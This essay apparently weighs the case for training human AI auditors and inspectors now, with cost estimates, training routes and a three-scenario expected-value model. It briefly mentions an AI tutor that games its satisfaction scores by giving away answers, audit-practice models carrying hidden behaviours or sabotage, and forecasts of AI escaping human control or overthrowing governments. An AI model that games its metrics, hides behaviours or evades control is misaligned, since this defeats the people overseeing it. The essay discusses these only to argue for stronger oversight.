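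A study of colonoscopies suggests that experienced doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the centres adopted the tool to 22.4 percent afterwards. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also can't show what happens to trainees who have never worked without AI, the group relevant to the missing junior loop.

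Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create realistic, personalised practice that teaches faster than ordinary jobs do, so people could gain experience without waiting for the right case to turn up. Oversight suits this approach unusually well. A trainee could examine the 56 models in AuditBench, each with a known hidden behaviour, and learn within hours whether a guess was right. In a real audit, the answer may take years or never come. An AI could also play a compliance manager who gives evasive answers, and afterwards show the trainee which questions would have exposed the problem.

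Such practice is useful only if it is hard. Catalini and colleagues warn of an AI tutor that raises its satisfaction scores by giving students the answers, which leaves them no more capable. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and a trainee who has seen 50 obvious saboteurs could become overconfident about spotting a subtle one. A training body could check whether the training worked by having its graduates look, without help, for kinds of faults the course didn't cover.

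Someone also has to pay for the training, since beginners used to cover their cost by doing routine work, and work done in a simulation can't be sold. MATS gives each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. A full year at that rate would cost about $117,000 per trainee, not counting housing, meals and the mentor's time. Companies have little reason to spend this on people who may leave for a competitor or a regulator, so governments and charities would have to pay for much of it.

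Experts would need regular practice too. The World Economic Forum compares them to pilots, who have to fly without the autopilot from time to time, and wants employers to require similar practice from people who supervise AI. If a team of 50 auditors spent one day in ten working without AI, it would need at most six more people to do the same work, and probably fewer, since the unaided audits would still count. On those days, a junior could also sit beside an expert and watch how a person finds a fault.

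## Is it worth training them now if transformative AI may come soon?

A graduate who starts a fellowship in January 2027 might not be able to audit a developer unaided until late 2030. Some forecasters think AI will match the best human experts in every field by then. Others don't expect full automation until around 2040, which would give the graduate close to ten years of useful work. Governments and charities have to decide whether to pay for the training without knowing which forecast is right.

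### How long does it take to produce an overseer?

Nobody seems to have measured how long a newcomer takes to become a competent AI overseer, and published advice covers only the early stages. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* suggests that people with some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field before they apply for jobs. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time study. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, an essay from summer 2026, describes many people who went from knowing very little to being top experts in a policy niche within 12 months. They could do this because many niches are so new that a newcomer can read nearly everything about one in a few months. But an auditor needs practice on real cases, not just reading, to learn to recognise an evasive compliance manager.

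The table adds to these figures an assumed six months for hiring and security checks and an assumed six months to three years of supervised work.

| Route | Study | Hiring and checks | Supervised work | Ready, if starting in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineer or auditor who retrains | 1 month | 6 months | 6 months | February 2028 |
| Newcomer who learns one policy niche | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | January 2029 |
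| Graduate who takes a fellowship | 3 months | 6 months | 3 years | October 2030 |
| Graduate who takes a doctorate | 6 years | 6 months | 1 year | July 2034 |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself explosively in the next three years and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

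OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under human supervision, and the company says its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Overseers' busiest period could therefore start in March 2028. Patel's 2030 date is a more plausible end point. The retrained engineer would be ready about two years before that date and the graduate just after it, while the doctorate makes sense only if Patel is wrong.

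### The case for starting now

The argument for training people now has four premises: oversight institutions will still exist after advanced AI arrives, some of their posts will need people, those people take years to prepare, and a government that starts late can't make up the lost time. If all four are true, training has to begin before anyone knows how many posts there will be.

Nobody appears to have made this argument in full for inspectors and auditors, but writers on AI safety careers have debated most of its parts. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives the basic theory. Early training is worth more because people have longer to use it. Early recruiting is worth more because recruits can recruit others, and an early start also helps with work that has to happen in a fixed order. But the further away a danger is, the more likely people are to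 prepare for the wrong one, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early, while early work on growth could be worth ten times as much.

In 2014, however, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was at least 25 years away. With less time left, the same theory favours direct work over recruiting and training. But in August 2026 Ord, whose median date for transformative AI was 2038, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that governments should prepare for early AI and still build institutions that may take many years.

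*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that persuading one equally talented friend to join the field almost doubles a person's lifetime impact. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60 percent named a programme or organisation that the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. This is decent evidence that such programmes can change careers, but the survey missed attendees who went into other work, so it can't show how many trainees a funder must pay for to get one useful worker.

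The sharpest disagreement is about long training. *Policy career planning* says spending six years on a doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane" if the next one to four years matter most. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written in early 2025, says building up the field "is on a deadline" and groups should favour people who could make a difference within two to three years.

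### Could events overtake the trainees?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI will be able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. If people do lose control that soon, overseers who qualify in 2030 will be too late to prevent it.

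A one-in-three chance that training comes too late reduces its expected value by only a third. Training would be worthless only if it were almost certain to come too late. Slowing AI development would also create oversight jobs. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and outside inspectors would have to check that they had paused. These inspectors would have to start almost at once, which favours retraining experienced people over starting with graduates.

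Past forecasts are another reason not to give up on slower training. *The short timelines strategy* cited a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 38 percent chance of AI being able to do 99 percent of remote jobs by the end of 2026. AI still can't do this. That alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, but a funder who cancelled a two-year course in January 2025 because of it would have no graduates now.

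### Could AI do the work, or speed up the training?

In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability, but accepted that this matters much less for policy and communications. It probably matters less for oversight too, because inspectors can be useful without being better researchers than the system they inspect. AI already runs tests better than it draws conclusions from them, and the law reserves some decisions for people. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a summary of a paper from the research group Forethought, says that rapid progress will force decisions on people that they can't always leave to future AI systems.

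Automation can also raise demand for workers before lowering it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the example of cash machines, which halved the number of staff each bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to open, so banks opened more, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years, until customers began banking on their phones. Cheaper AI audits could lead governments to require more of them.

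Faster training is a better reason to wait, but only if the early training turns out to be useless, as Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests it sometimes will, or if the money saved by waiting would train many more people. Suppose that in July 2028 new simulators cut supervised practice from three years to one. A graduate who starts then needs 21 months in all and is ready in April 2030, six months before one who starts in January 2027 and trains entirely by the old method. But if the earlier graduate switches to the simulators in July 2028, with nine months of practice done, the remaining 27 months of practice would take only nine. That graduate would be ready in April 2029, a year before the one who waited.

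### What if nobody pays for the posts?

Governments may not hire the people who are trained. The European AI Office has only 71 enforcement staff. If training programmes produce hundreds of overseers a year while public bodies stay this small, many graduates will have to work elsewhere, most obviously for AI developers.

Some of them might then speed up the technology they had trained to check. One reader of the Coefficient Giving essay calculated that 3 MATS alumni work on making AI more capable for every 100 who work on safety, while another put the ratio at 1 to 8. A third reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of earlier efforts to build the field, which may therefore have done more harm than good. The essay's author replied that those efforts also created the movement that takes AI risk seriously, and that AI now attracts so much other money and talent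 that new programmes will hardly speed it up. That last point seems right for inspectors, since a course on interviewing staff and tracing records teaches little about building a better model.

Funding can also arrive suddenly. *Policy career planning* compares the coming years to March 2020, when some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans. Others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. If a government wanted 1,000 more AI overseers after a disaster, and the field could take on only 200 trainees a year, as in an earlier example, admitting them all would alone take five years.

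Higher pay could bring in experts from companies and audit firms at once, but most of them would leave a gap where they work now. Some organisations already have more ideas than they can staff. According to Todd, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough people for one or two per quarter, so the list would take between almost four and seven and a half years. A late start is therefore hard to correct, but not impossible, since higher pay would also attract some people who now do unrelated work.

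### Would the same people do more good in technical work?

The people best able to train overseers could also work on making AI safe. The Coefficient Giving essay claims that many recent hires at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the British testing institute would do more good by helping to found or lead organisations that bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also recommends considering such work as a career. But *The short timelines strategy* advises student organisers who already do useful research not to give up research time for organising.

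Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, is less sure. He told the essay's author that it was unclear whether Redwood's research or MATS's training of researchers had produced more good work, but that MATS looked at least competitive.

The answer depends heavily on how much time is left. Suppose an expert spends half their time for one year training one person, who then works as well as the expert. The training takes six months of expert work. If time runs out 18 months after the training began, the trainee has done six months of work, just enough to make up for the training. If there are ten years, the trainee works for nine of them. If the trainee is only half as good as the expert, making up for the training takes two years instead of 18 months.

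### An example with three scenarios

All the probabilities and shares in this example are invented. A funder considers training 100 graduates from January 2027, and three things could happen:

- Oversight is foreclosed: people lose control of AI, or hand all the checking to machines, before the graduates are ready.
- Governments need overseers quickly: only a fifth of the graduates are ready in time, and they work for three years before AI can do the job.
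- AI spreads slowly: half of the graduates find oversight posts and work in them for ten years.

| Scenario | Probability | Share of trainees who are useful | Years of useful work each | Expected years from 100 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight foreclosed | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Needed quickly | 30% | 20% | 3 | 18 |
| Slow spread | 40% | 50% | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 100% | | | 218 |

If supervising three graduates takes half an expert's time, training all 100 for three years takes 50 years of expert time. The programme would then produce about 4.4 years of oversight for each year of expert time. At the MATS rate of $117,000 per trainee per year, it would cost about $35 million, or $161,000 per expected year of oversight, not including the overseers' later salaries.

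Pessimism about timing would reverse this result only if the chance of foreclosure exceeded 84 percent, with the other two scenarios kept in proportion. The programme would then return fewer years than the experts put in. Weak funding would have the same effect only if the share of graduates who find posts in the slow scenario fell from 50 percent to below 8 percent.

The value of the experts' time could reverse the result much more easily. If a year of their technical work now is worth more than 4.4 years of later oversight, they should not spend that year training others. At a 60 percent chance of foreclosure, the threshold falls to 2.5 years. Technical work might also make foreclosure less likely, which training in this example cannot do. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view should therefore probably leave the best technical researchers where they are and find other teachers, such as a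 retired bank examiner who can teach people to trace a decision through company records.

Over 90 percent of the programme's expected value comes from the slow scenario. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) gives one reason to take that scenario seriously. Lambert expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years, but doubts that this will make the models dramatically different in nature.

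### Which training keeps its value?

In the example, retraining experienced people works better than training graduates. Suppose that 100 engineers and auditors need one year of supervision, and that 60 percent of them are useful in both the quick and the slow scenario. They would provide 294 expected years of oversight, 54 from the quick scenario and 240 from the slow one. Supervising them would take only 17 expert-years, so each expert-year would yield nearly 18 years of oversight. The number of such people willing to move into oversight would limit this approach.

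For graduates, what the training covers matters as much as how long it takes. Todd expects social skills, judgement in messy situations and skills that make AI more useful to keep their value longest. For an overseer, these include interviewing employees, preserving evidence and deciding which of an AI auditor's warnings to follow up. These skills apply to any model, and a hospital or bank regulator could use them if jobs in AI oversight never appeared. Knowing how to get around one model's safeguards is useful now but may be out of date within months.

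Training in stages also helps if staff are needed sooner than expected. If graduates learn to review suspicious transcripts in the first few months, they can help an institute that is suddenly short of staff in 2028, long before their full training ends. A government could also keep a register of people who have other jobs but practise this work for a week each year. Practice for 200 people would take 1,000 working days a year, the equivalent of five full-time staff.

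Doctorates are useful mainly in the slow scenario, but some problems probably need that depth of training, such as proving how a data centre used its chips. Funding a few dozen would be a cheap hedge. Training programmes are also worth continuing at a small scale, because restarting them later would be harder. *The short timelines strategy* makes a similar point about student groups, where finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has shut down.
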